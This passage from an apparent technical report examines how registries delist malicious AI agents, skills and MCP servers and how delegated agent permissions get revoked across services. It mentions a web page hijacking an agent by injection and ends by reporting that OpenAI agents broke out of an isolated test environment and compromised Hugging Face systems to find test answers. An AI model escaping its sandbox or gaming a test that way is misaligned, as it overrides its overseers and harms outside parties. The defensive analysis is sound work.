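*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined all 66,157 skills publicly available on ClawHub on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%. On 15 July, 86 days later, 604 of the 627 (96%) could no longer be identified in the registry's records. Of the 23 that remained, 19 were labelled "malicious" and four "suspicious". The two dates do not show how long each skill was available, or whether ClawHub or the publisher removed it.

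The researchers' software flagged 2,473 candidate skills, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious by running the skills and reviewing the evidence by hand. If ClawHub had removed every candidate automatically, about three-quarters of the removals would have been skills the researchers could not confirm as malicious.

A malicious package can take much longer to detect when it also does its advertised job. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email, and in 2025 it secretly sent a copy of every outgoing message to an attacker. This went on for weeks before anyone noticed, according to *The First Malicious MCP Server Exfiltrated Data for Weeks* (Dumbris, 2026). Removing such a package from npm prevents new installations, but installed copies can continue to leak email until their owners uninstall them.

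In an extreme case on PyPI, a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud was available from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times in that period, according to *CHASE* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) compared release and download dates and found that 72% of the malicious entries persisted for a long time after they were discovered.

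### Copies in downstream registries

Many people find servers through marketplaces and other catalogues that copy the MCP Registry's data. Under the MCP Registry's guidance, these downstream registries should fetch new data regularly but infrequently, for example once an hour. They should also keep each server's status up to date, but can choose whether to remove deleted servers. A marketplace could therefore follow the guidance and still offer malware that it has marked as deleted.

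Whether a removal reaches a marketplace depends on how the marketplace fetches the data. The MCP Registry leaves deleted servers out of its full list by default. A marketplace that replaces its old list with the new one will drop a deleted server, but one that only adds new entries and updates existing ones will keep it indefinitely. If the marketplace instead requests everything that has changed since its last visit, the registry automatically includes deleted servers with their new status, so the marketplace can find and remove them.

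An hourly fetch can delay removal by up to an hour, and a second catalogue that copies the marketplace hourly can add another hour. That delay matters when a package is popular. In a case Microsoft describes, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious package for the programming tool Nx Console, and users activated it 6,000 times in 36 minutes. At that rate, another hour would allow 10,000 more activations.

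Python packages have had this problem for years. The Python Package Index (PyPI) has mirrors, which are servers that copy its packages so people can download them from somewhere closer. When PyPI removes a malicious package, the mirrors get no formal notice, according to *IntelliRadar* (2024). Some mirroring software, such as Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. *IntelliRadar* found over 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors run by Chinese universities and companies, and people had downloaded one of them from mirrors more than 600 times.

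*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) later found over 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors. The two studies used different detection methods, so the increase does not prove that the problem grew. Tsinghua University and Tencent removed the packages from their mirrors after the researchers notified them, which suggests these operators were willing to act but did not know what PyPI had removed.

Copies can also outlast the original source. Go programmers often download packages through a proxy that stores its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied a malware campaign in which packages often remained available from the proxy long after their source code disappeared from GitHub. At least 1,577 of the campaign's files had reached the proxy before their GitHub sources disappeared.

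A directory can avoid stale copies by storing only links. *Context Matters* (2026) describes two skill directories, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, that send users to GitHub for the files. If GitHub removes a malicious skill, the links in both directories stop working. But the directories have little control over what they list, because whoever controls the GitHub address can change the files. The researchers found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven projects a stranger could have taken over, and they reserved the account names to keep attackers from claiming them. Li and Gao had earlier found the same danger in catalogues of MCP servers.

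### What NandaIndex can drop

NandaIndex also stores links. It can drop the record of an agent it lists directly, such as the bakery's, without affecting anyone else. It has less control when the record points to a company's whole catalogue or to a gateway.

Suppose a supermarket chain registers a catalogue of 40 agents, and one of them starts leaking customers' addresses. NandaIndex has a single record for the chain. Clients can find the leaking agent as long as the index keeps that record, but dropping it would also stop them from finding the other 39 through the index. Only the chain can remove one entry from its catalogue. The 2025 design has the same limitation when the index points to a company's own registry. With a gateway, the index may not even record which agents are behind it.

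The index operator could threaten to drop the pointer unless the chain removes the leaking agent. This would put some pressure on a chain that gets much of its business through NandaIndex, but little on one that also publishes the catalogue on its own domain, where clients can find it without the index.

The July 2026 draft defines no exchange of records between registries, so a removal also affects only the registry that makes it. Suppose the bakery registers its agent with two registries, A and B, using the same file on its website as proof. If A delists the agent for fraud, B receives no notice. A client that uses B still gets a valid record, and if it checks for revocation, it will probably check at B too. Anyone the bakery defrauds must therefore report it to every registry that lists it.

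One argument for this separation is that a malicious or compromised registry can suppress legitimate records, as Raskar and colleagues warn. If every registry automatically copied A's removals, an attacker who controlled A could make an honest bakery disappear from all of them, and a mistake like NuGet's would spread as widely. Registries could instead send each other notices of removals, with the reasons and evidence, and each could decide for itself. That would be slower than automatic copying, but B would at least know it had a case to examine.

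### Coming back under a new name

After ClawHub removed the skill "clawhub", the attacker immediately published a renamed version, "clawdhub1", which soon had nearly 100 installations, according to Intelligibberish. That is about 1% of the original's 7,743 downloads, so the removal had some effect. But the replacement had been available for only about two days when the report appeared, and publishing it took almost no effort.

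Delisting deters an attacker only if starting again costs more than the attacker expects to gain. Let v be the attacker's average gain per hour while a listing is up, T the number of hours before the registry removes it, and c the cost of a new identity and a new listing. It pays to return whenever

v × T > c

If c is close to zero, returning is worthwhile for an attacker however quickly the registry acts. In the ClawHavoc campaign, c was very low. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that publishing on ClawHub required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The waiting period did little to raise c, because an attacker can open several accounts in advance and let them age. The twelve accounts in the campaign looked like those of honest newcomers. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so a new listing did not have to build a reputation gradually.

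A limit on uploads helps only if accounts are hard to get. By default, the MCP Registry allows each user to publish ten times a day. Under that limit, the ClawHub account with 677 malicious skills would have needed 68 days to publish them. The campaign's twelve accounts could have published all 1,184 of its skills in ten days, and 119 accounts could have done it in one day.

A registry can instead search for the harmful content, which may stay the same when the name changes. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) searched 137,470 skills and found 22, published from three accounts, that installed the ClawHavoc malware. One skill appeared under two of the accounts with an identical payload. The researchers had to decode disguised installation commands to find these skills, and an attacker could disguise them differently next time.

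Searching for similar skills instead of identical payloads finds more copies but also returns many clean skills. The ClawHavoc attackers had added malware to legitimate skills, so the infected versions were very similar to the clean ones, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96. Only three of the skills that the search linked to the infected ones also carried the payload. A registry that removed everything similar to a malicious skill would therefore remove mostly clean skills.

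The registry could block the network address of a server that runs on the publisher's own machine. In the MCP Registry, however, deleting an entry can free its address for another listing. In April, a reviewer of a change proposed by stationeros (2026) explained that a publisher must mark a deprecated server's entry as deleted before using its address in a new entry. This is convenient for an honest publisher who renames a server. But if the same rule applies when a moderator deletes a server, its owner can list the same address again under a new name, unless the registry also keeps a list of blocked addresses.

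The cost of a new identity depends on what proof the registry accepts. The MCP Registry requires publishers to verify their namespace, the first part of a server's name, through GitHub, DNS or a website. A GitHub account is free, while a domain has a yearly fee. NandaIndex also accepts mailboxes, which many providers offer for free. If it delisted the bakery's domain for fraud, the owner could open a mailbox and register a personal agent the same day.

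Raskar and colleagues recommend that registries withhold a name until the publisher proves its authority over it, and that they detect confusingly similar names. These measures work against impostors, and the second might have caught "clawdhub1". They would not stop the dishonest owner, because the new mailbox has a different name and belongs to that person.

Dumbris proposes that publishers sign their packages with keys tied to verified identities, so that losing an identity costs something. However, expensive identity checks would exclude some of the small publishers that NandaIndex is now meant to serve. Dumbris also recommends a quarantine, in which users can see a new listing but cannot run it until it passes a check. The attacker earns nothing during quarantine, and if the check finds the malware, T is zero. The articles promote MCPProxy, a product that quarantines listings this way,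 but the argument doesn't depend on the product.

A quarantine works less well against the fraudulent bakery, whose program may contain nothing harmful and so pass the check. Relying parties can protect themselves by limiting what they entrust to new agents. A café might accept a new agent's offer of bread on delivery but refuse to pay in advance until the agent had filled a month of orders. The dishonest owner would then have to supply real bread for a month under each new name.

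## Ending sessions and delegated permissions already in use

Delisting an agent does not interrupt work it has already begun, because the agent no longer needs the registry once it has connected to other services. It still has open connections, tokens that those services accept, and perhaps sub-agents to which it has delegated some of its permissions. Stopping it requires those services to start refusing it.

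An untested proposal from Accenture Labs, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), uses the example of a holiday to show how permissions spread. In a simplified version, a user in Los Angeles wants a trip to Paris for two and gives a travel agent a budget of $5,000. The travel agent brings in a flight agent and lets it spend up to $1,500. When the user approves the plan, the flight agent buys the tickets through a payment tool that another company runs.

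Suppose a malicious web page hijacks the flight agent halfway through its task. The agent presents its permission with each order, so the payment tool doesn't need to look the agent up in the registry and won't detect a delisting.

### What a connected agent holds

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves the access, and the server issues an access token, which the program attaches to its requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that MCP's developers have settled on OAuth. Because long tasks can outlast an access token, an agent may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens while the user is away.

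Some services check the token only when a session opens. If the payment tool works this way, cancelling the flight agent's token prevents the agent from opening another session but doesn't end the current one.

South also warns that agents often act with the user's own credentials, so a service can't distinguish the agent from the user. Revoking the travel agent's access may then log the user out too. The remedy is a token that names both the user who granted the permission and the agent using it. The payment tool can then refuse the flight agent and still serve the user, and its logs show which of them placed an order.

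### Revoking a token at its issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, an IETF standard from 2013, lets programs ask the authorization server to cancel a token. If the payment tool checks every token with that server, it will refuse the flight agent's next order. If it verifies tokens itself or reuses an earlier answer, it may accept several more orders. As Liu and colleagues point out in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, the standard acknowledges that the cancellation may reach some servers later than others.

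A newer Internet-Draft, *Global Token Revocation*, distinguishes between accepting a request to revoke tokens and completing it. The authorization server may send a notice on completion. A request is complete once the server has dealt with the tokens and requires a new login, even if the payment tool and other services that accept the tokens have not confirmed the revocation.

If the flight agent is still registered with the authorization server, revoking its tokens may not keep it out for long, because it may be able to request new ones. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and all its access rights. To de-provision an agent, a company would delete its account and tell every connected service to remove the agent from its lists of permitted users. This is the right way to retire an agent, but it seems excessive for a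 hijacked one that its owner can clean up.

### Pushing the news to services

The authorization server can notify the payment tool of a revocation without waiting for it to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how a transmitter sends signed security events to receivers. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, including one for a revoked session. When the user withdraws the travel agent's access, the authorization server sends this event to the payment company, which ends the sessions that depended on that access. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets the login provider send a service a direct instruction such as "Unauthorize". South expects these methods to spread revocations in nearly real time.

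As with a registry's pushed notices, only subscribers receive these events. The payment company can subscribe in advance, but a seat-selection service that the flight agent found in a registry five minutes ago probably won't have done so.

Receivers can get events by push, where the transmitter sends them at once, or by polling, where the receiver requests new ones. Liu and colleagues tested both with Keycloak, an open-source login server. A gateway that relied on polling kept accepting calls until its receiver next polled, and then refused all 225 test calls. However, polling could not recover a pushed event that the receiver had acknowledged but never acted on, because Keycloak counted acknowledged events as delivered and left them out of later polls.

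### Tokens that services check offline

Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. The travel agent could take its $5,000 token, add the conditions "flights only" and "at most $1,500", and pass the result to the flight agent. The payment tool can verify the original permission and the added conditions from the token itself. This works well with many short-lived agents, because no central server has to approve each step.

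Offline delegation also makes the permission hard to withdraw. The authorization server has no record of the flight agent's token, and the payment tool accepts the token without checking with the server. South writes that if the user revokes the travel agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to pass the revocation down a chain of offline tokens that may have been passed on several times. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard or even impossible when the receiver validates everything offline.

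Alternatively, the travel agent can ask the authorization server for a narrower token each time it delegates. The server then has a record of the flight agent and can revoke its token, but every delegation has to wait for the server.

Subramanian and Sengupta want to keep their travel agents free to delegate while giving the user an "emergency stop". They discuss three ways to do it:

- Tokens expire after about five minutes, so the user's stop takes effect when the next refresh fails.
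- Each token refers to the one it came from. Before a purchase, the payment tool follows the chain back to the user and checks every link. If the user has revoked the travel agent's permission, the tool finds out and refuses the order.
- The issuer publishes a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents the whole set of valid tokens. Each token comes with a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails against the new value once the issuer removes the token.

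The second method lets anyone in the chain stop everything below them, but longer chains take longer to check. If each check takes 50 milliseconds and the payment tool makes them one after another, two links take 100 milliseconds and ten take half a second. That hardly matters when someone is buying a plane ticket, and Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually acceptable. The accumulator avoids a separate query for each link, but they describe it as complex to manage. The payment tool also needs the accumulator's current value, so an outdated copy causes the same problem as an outdated status list.

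Their design uses revocation in routine bookings as well as emergencies. At first, the flight agent can hold seats but not pay for them. After the user approves the plan, the travel agent revokes the "hold" tokens and issues new ones for booking. If revocations reach services slowly, old permissions will overlap with new ones even when nothing goes wrong.

### Limiting the number of operations

Since nobody can guarantee that a revocation will arrive in time, South, like Parakhin, recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows. If the flight agent's token allows 20 operations, the agent can perform only 20, even if the revocation never arrives.

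If a token limits the number of operations, something has to count them. If only the payment tool accepts the token, it can keep the count itself. But if an airline, a hotel and the payment tool all accept the same token and count separately, a limit of 20 allows 60 operations. A shared counter would prevent this, but each service would have to contact it before acting, which gives up the advantage of offline tokens.

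Delegation can also multiply an agent's allowance. A travel agent with a limit of 20 operations could give each of five sub-agents a token for 20, allowing 100 in all. It should instead divide its allowance among the sub-agents, and the services need a way to verify that it did.

The number of operations is also a poor measure of harm, because searching for a flight and buying one each count as one operation. For the Paris trip, the useful limit would be one purchase of at most $1,500 and a larger number of searches. A hijacker could then buy one wrong pair of tickets but not empty the account.

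### Six stages from revocation to refusal

Gateways are servers that stand between agents and tools and decide which calls to let through. When the user presses the emergency stop, the authorization server might report success because it has recorded the revocation, because the payment company has acknowledged it, or because every gateway that handles payments has started refusing the agent. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages to distinguish these cases.

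| Stage | What has happened | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authorization server marks the permission as withdrawn |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed notice | The notice is waiting to go to the payment company |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The payment company's receiving server replies that it has arrived |
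| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | The notice is saved on that server |
| C4 | Every assigned gateway has installed the refusal and returned a receipt | All the company's gateways now refuse orders under that permission |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period | No charge has gone through |

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The earlier stages aren't enough because they don't show whether every gateway is enforcing the revocation. Once the payment company has stored the notice, all its gateways may have received it and refuse the flight agent, or one may not have received it and accept an order. Someone who sees only the first four stages can't tell these cases apart because the evidence is the same in both.

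#### The experiment with 16 hosts

To measure the effect of this gap, Liu and colleagues set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and the others ran Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, the program that made the calls, and a controller for the fault. Receiver A passed revocations to four gateways and receiver B to the other four.

The program made 225 calls, 112 to create files and 113 to add rows to a database. Liu and colleagues based the calls on a public benchmark of agent tasks but replaced the original actions with harmless, reversible ones. They counted the files and rows at the two services instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

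Each round had three phases. In the normal delivery phase, both receivers passed the revocation on to their gateways. In the fault phase, receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its message did not reach its four gateways. In the recovery phase, the message arrived. Liu and colleagues ran 30 rounds, then repeated all 30 on a second set of 16 machines.

| Phase | Calls allowed in each round | Calls allowed in 30 rounds | Files and rows created in 30 rounds |
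|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |
| Message to B's gateways undelivered | 112 of 225 (49.78%) | 3,360 of 6,750 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |

The second set of machines gave exactly the same results. Every call that a gateway allowed during the fault also took effect, although both receivers had acknowledged and stored the revocation.

The layout of the experiment determines the figure of 49.78%. The program gave each of the eight gateways 28 of the 225 calls, and the one left over went to one of receiver A's gateways. B's four gateways therefore had 112 of the 225 calls. If B had served two of the eight gateways, its share would have been about a quarter. Liu and colleagues had fixed the assignment and predicted the number before the run. The experiment shows what happens when such a message goes missing, but they state that the figure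 is not an incident rate and that the 60 identical rounds are not 60 independent samples of real systems.

They reproduced the result on a single machine with Open Policy Agent, an independently developed program that decides which requests to allow. This time the update did not reach the file service, and all 112 file calls went through while the 113 database calls failed. The gap is therefore not specific to their own gateway program, though they also wrote the code that connected the parts.

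#### The run with a live agent

In the main experiment, the program made its calls whether or not earlier ones had succeeded. A real agent might give up after a refusal or try another tool. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from the benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, on ten tasks with files and databases. They ran each task twice with no revocation, twice with the revocation message delivered normally and twice with the message undelivered, making 60 runs in all.

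In the runs with a revocation, the experimenters logged the user out after the agent made its first tool call but before it saw the result, then waited until the receivers had verified the notice. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls in 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused all of them, and no files or databases changed. With the undelivered message, the agent made 344 more calls in 18 of the 20 runs. The gateways allowed all of them, and the agent made 66 changes to files and 79 to databases, 145 in total.

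The difference between 31 and 344 doesn't measure how much harm revocation prevents, because the agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and agents that met refusals tended to stop early. Only four of the 60 runs passed the benchmark's test of success, so the evidence concerns an agent that often acted without finishing its task. It also comes from one small model more than a year old. Still, the agent made changes in 16 of the 20 runs with the undelivered message, so a missed revocation matters outside a scripted test too.

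#### How to tell that a revocation has worked

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that collects receipts from the gateways and reports of effects from the services. It can report a revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain for lack of evidence, or violated. A late receipt doesn't erase a violation, so a charge that went through at noon stays on record as a violation even if the last gateway starts refusing at one o'clock.

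Liu and colleagues compared three rules on eight scenarios, only one of which was a completed revocation. The first rule, which counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it, wrongly accepted the other seven. The second, which waited for receipts from every gateway, wrongly accepted five, because some forbidden actions had already gone through and some evidence was missing. The third, the full monitor, made no mistakes, but Liu and colleagues wrote the scenarios to test it, so this is a check of its logic and not an independent trial.

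Backup delivery paths can narrow the gap. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues combined pushed notices with an independent repair path. When 20% of the direct notices failed, each gateway wrongly accepted an average of 0.9 calls, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly polled a log instead. When half the notices failed, the average with the repair path rose to only 1.7, but this method needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance. Polling needed 6.0 messages per gateway in both cases.

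The cloud experiments used one region, one type of fault and one version of Keycloak, whose support for shared signals is experimental. Liu and colleagues wrote the receivers, the gateways in the main experiment and the code that matched a logout to an agent's permission. The monitor covers only gateways registered with it. If the payment company forgot to register an old gateway, the monitor could report a complete revocation while that gateway kept accepting orders.

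### Which sub-agents should lose authority

So far, the user has wanted to stop everything below the travel agent. Withdrawing a single permission is more complicated when agents have several sources of authority. Suppose the user also has a calendar agent, which has separately authorised the flight agent to rebook flights when meetings move. If the travel agent withdraws the permission it gave the flight agent, the flight agent can still rebook flights for the calendar agent.

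Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw such permissions as a graph, with an arrow from whoever grants a permission to whoever receives it. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from the user. When somebody withdraws one permission, the rule is:

agents that lose authority = agents with a path before the withdrawal − agents with a path after it

If the travel agent withdraws its permission, the flight agent and the payment tool both still have a delegation path through the calendar agent, so neither should lose authority. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn permission would cut off both, which Liu and colleagues call over-revocation.

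Under-revocation leaves permissions in place that should end. Without the calendar agent, the flight agent and the payment tool should both lose authority. If the travel company cancels permissions only in its own systems, it may revoke the flight agent's but not those of the payment tool, which belongs to another company and may still be due to charge a second instalment.

Preserving other permissions would be a mistake if somebody had hijacked the flight agent, because the attacker could keep using the calendar agent's permission. The user then has to withdraw both permissions, and the system must calculate the effect of withdrawing them together. If the system calculates each withdrawal separately, the other permission still supplies a path each time, so nobody loses authority and the attacker keeps access. In random graphs where agents had several sources of authority, Liu and colleagues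 found that handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 groups of withdrawals.

Their system, VERA, also lets the payment company check a claim about who has lost authority without asking a central server. Whoever grants a permission signs it, and the operator of the receiving agent signs a complete list of the permissions the agent has accepted. A false claim that the flight agent has lost all authority would fail the check, because the calendar agent's permission is on the signed list. The check depends on operators signing honest lists.

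#### Tests of VERA

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. This gave 500 records with 2,000 signed permissions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority.

They then compared methods on 1,960 withdrawals of single permissions. VERA's rule was always right, but only because it was also the standard of correctness. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn permission gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling only within one operator's systems did so in 49.0%. The single-operator method missed agents in all 880 cases where authority should have ended at another operator. In each of 320 cases where an agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent, while cancelling everything below the permission cut it off.

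VERA also rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 proofs that left out a permission. For a graph of 2,000 agents, VERA took about two milliseconds to work out which agents had lost authority and about 464 milliseconds to verify the proof, mostly because of the signatures. A service does this once per revocation, not for every order.

The workflows were controlled examples, so the percentages do not show how common such errors are. Liu and colleagues also examined 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 had a step with more than one parent. This suggests that shared agents are common, though the order in which a program runs its steps isn't the same as a chain of permissions.

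The rule does not fit every permission. If a purchase needs approval from both the travel agent and the calendar agent, losing either approval should end the authority to make it, which requires a different calculation. VERA also does not cover delivery of the revocation. It determines who should lose authority once a service has received the message, but the payment company can still miss it, as receiver B's gateways did.

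### When queued work has ended

Suppose the flight agent places an order in the payment company's queue before the user cancels the trip. The travel agent confirms the cancellation, its program exits, and the authorization server revokes its token. An hour later, the payment company processes the order and charges $1,500, because it checked the permission only when it accepted the order.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine what each of these signals leaves open:

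| Signal | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The travel agent confirms the cancellation | It accepted or attempted the request | Sub-agents continue, and queued orders go through |
| Its program exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other agents continue |
| The authorization server revokes its token | The server no longer accepts that token | Services use tokens derived from it or complete orders they have already accepted |
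| The payment company reports an empty queue | It had no waiting orders when it looked | An order already on its way arrives afterwards |

In both MCP and A2A, cancelling a task is a request to stop the work and doesn't guarantee that it has stopped. Zhu and Wang cite an earlier study, *Stop Means Stop*, which found that tasks in agent frameworks sometimes kept running after a cancellation or a timeout.

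They call the desired end state root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original authorisation, here the user's permission to the travel agent. A system reaches quiescence when nothing can cause a new protected effect, such as a charge, under that authorisation, and when every relevant action that services accepted before they shut it out is accounted for. Other work may continue. Their protocol gets there in these steps:

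1. The authorization server permanently retires the permission. Nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under it any more. The server also fixes the list of services involved and of messages already sent between them. This step is the cut.
2. Each service that can cause an effect installs a fence, which makes it refuse any further action under the retired permission. For the payment company, the check has to take place at the last decision before a charge goes through, not only when an order enters the queue.
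3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence and what is still open.
4. A coordinator matches every message sent with a record of its acceptance, rejection or expiry. It compares individual messages and not just totals, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out in a total.
5. A verifier declares the permission "quiescent", "not quiescent" if it finds work still open, or "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory.

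The cut cannot install every fence at the same time, so the payment company may accept an order after the user presses stop but before its fence is in place. The verdict can still be "quiescent" as long as the company issues a receipt for that charge. The verdict means that no further charges can follow, but it doesn't mean the user gets the $1,500 back.

Like VERA, the protocol lets work continue if it has another source of authority, but it requires an explicit switch. Even if the calendar agent has also authorised it, the flight agent can't continue the travel agent's task until a service makes a new decision under the calendar agent's permission and records that the same task now depends on that permission. The switch can't widen what the flight agent is allowed to do.

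#### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang built a working version and tested it on 17 cases. The central comparison used a worker program that had already scheduled an action when the stop request came:

| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 of 2 |
| Made the cut but installed no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Made the cut and installed the fence | 0 of 2 |

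The worker scheduled the same kind of action each time, so the difference in results came from the fence. The fence also held after a restart and when a program started before the cut tried to use outdated information. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 records and rejected all 44 altered ones, in which Zhu and Wang had changed the facts and recalculated the digests to make the changes less obvious.

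The tests ran on a local system with simulated effects, without a real payment company, queue or agent service. They show that the program follows its own rules, including the rule that missing evidence never counts as success. They did not test whether outside companies would install fences or provide the receipts.

Without that cooperation, the protocol can't reach a positive verdict. If the seat-selection service that the flight agent found in a registry has no fence and no way to report pending work, an outsider can't tell whether the service has finished or still has an order waiting. The verdict stays "indeterminate" however long the user waits. Until the service provides the missing evidence, the user's protection depends on limits set beforehand, such as the $1,500 budget.

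## How long it would take to cut off an agent

Cut-off time is the time from an agent's first harmful act until the last relying party refuses it. It is the sum of six delays:

cut-off time = detection + attribution + decision + publication + propagation + enforcement

| Delay | When it ends | What a registry can do to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | Collect complaints from many relying parties in one place |
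| Attribution | They know which agent caused it and who vouches for that agent | Name the publisher and the issuers in the record |
| Decision | Somebody with the power to withdraw trust orders it | Fix the rules and deadlines in advance |
| Publication | The issuer or registry has changed its records | Change its own records at once |
| Propagation | The last relying party has received the change, or its old copy has run out | Set short cache lifetimes or send notices |
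| Enforcement | The last relying party refuses the agent | Ask relying parties to confirm that they refuse it |

A registry has the most control over publication and propagation. Although it observes only lookups and not what an agent does afterwards, it can also help with detection by collecting complaints. One café whose bread doesn't arrive may blame a late van, but a registry that receives twenty such complaints in a morning has good reason to suspect the bakery's agent.

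Cut-off time lasts until the last relying party receives the removal, so the average delay is a poor guide to it. Suppose 100 clients each refresh their copy of a record once an hour, at random times. After a removal, a client takes 30 minutes on average to receive the update, but the slowest of the 100 takes just over 59 minutes on average (60 × 100/101).

The sum also applies only if each step waits for the one before it. A relying party that notices something wrong can block an agent immediately, without knowing who runs it or asking anyone to revoke anything. However, this protects only that relying party, and the agent can carry on elsewhere.

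### Testing the claim of sub-second revocation

The "sub-second revocation" that Raskar and colleagues promised for NANDA in 2025 can refer only to publication and propagation, since no index can guarantee that somebody will notice a fraud within a second. Even for those two delays, it requires three things:

- The relying party queries the agent's status at every interaction, including each call in a session that is already open.
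- Nobody reuses an earlier answer, neither the relying party nor a content delivery network in between.
- The relying party can reach the issuer's status server, and refuses the agent if it can't.

Two other features of the same design make these conditions harder to meet. Raskar and colleagues list offline verification of credentials as an advantage, but an offline client can't check for revocations. They also suggest keeping copies of AgentFacts documents on servers close to users, which speeds up lookups but means that a copy may be out of date. Clients could still use both features if they made a separate, fresh status query each time.

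That query takes time. The translation agent in the paper's sample document has 300 milliseconds to answer a request, and it answers 95% of requests within 280. A client that waited for a status check before each request could therefore spend only 20 milliseconds on the check and still get 95% of answers within the limit. It could save time by sending the text and the status query together and discarding the translation if the agent turned out to be revoked, but the revoked agent would already have the text.

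Checking every call would also increase the load on status servers. A million agents that each took part in ten calls a second would generate ten million queries a second, though these would be spread across many issuers.

The 2025 paper reports no measurement of revocation delay and leaves formal revocation protocols to future work. *Data Facts* (2026), a later proposal for agents that find one another through NANDA to describe their datasets, reports a test in which enforcing cache lifetimes reduced errors from out-of-date data from 38% to 9%. The test involved datasets, not withdrawn agents, but it suggests that cache lifetimes reduce reliance on old information without ending it. *Data Facts* still lists token revocation among its future extensions. For now, sub-second revocation seems to be a design target.

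### Ten calls a second after the decision

Suppose an agent and one relying party exchange ten calls a second, and the issuer or registry decides to withdraw the agent and publishes the decision instantly. The number of further calls depends on what the relying party checks. The first row uses one second to represent NANDA's claim, and the other rows use the lifetimes in NANDA's 2025 design.

| What the relying party relies on | Longest delay after the decision | Most calls in that time | Assumptions |
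|---|---|---|---|
| A status check on every call | 1 second | 10 | The status server answers, nobody reuses an old answer, and no answer means refusal |
| A five-minute credential | 300 seconds | 3,000 | The issuer signed it just before the decision and won't renew it; the relying party checks the expiry time on every call; clocks agree |
| An index record cached for an hour | 3,600 seconds | 36,000 | The relying party fetched it just before the removal, checks no credential, and stops when the index no longer returns the agent |
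| A static endpoint cached for six hours | 21,600 seconds | 216,000 | The relying party saved the address just before the removal and must return to the index when the six hours end |
| An open session | No limit set by the index | No limit set by the index | The relying party checks nothing until the session closes |

These are maximums, and the averages are half as large if the decision comes at a random moment. An open session adds 864,000 calls for each day it lasts. With several relying parties, the overall total is the sum of their individual totals.

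The delays from two caches can also add up. Suppose a client fetches the index record at 11:59 and the registry delists the agent at noon. At 12:58 the client uses its saved record to fetch the AgentFacts document, which remains on the publisher's domain after delisting. The document supplies an endpoint that the client may keep for six hours. The client can therefore use the agent until 18:58, almost seven hours after the delisting. At ten calls a second, that is about 250,000 calls. If the client has also saved the AgentFacts document's address, it can keep renewing the endpoint without returning to the index.

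Ten calls a second is a high rate for an agent that has to think between steps. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July, the company counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected the length of the campaign, so the rate is uncertain. Even if the agents had taken all those actions in two days, the average would be about one every ten seconds.

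At one action every 22 seconds, an agent could take about 14 actions with a five-minute credential and about 980 with a six-hour endpoint. Even a few actions can do great damage. The agents needed only one crafted file to make a Hugging Face server reveal its passwords and keys.

### How long detection and attribution took in 2026

Two incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 give an idea of the delays before a decision to cut off an agent. Neither involved a discovery registry, so they are evidence of how long people take to notice and trace an agent, but not of how well a registry works. Both involved agents in a company's internal training and testing, which differ from the agents a small business lists.

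#### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The agents broke out of it and looked for the test answers on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The report's log dates the first disclosure of internal data to 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

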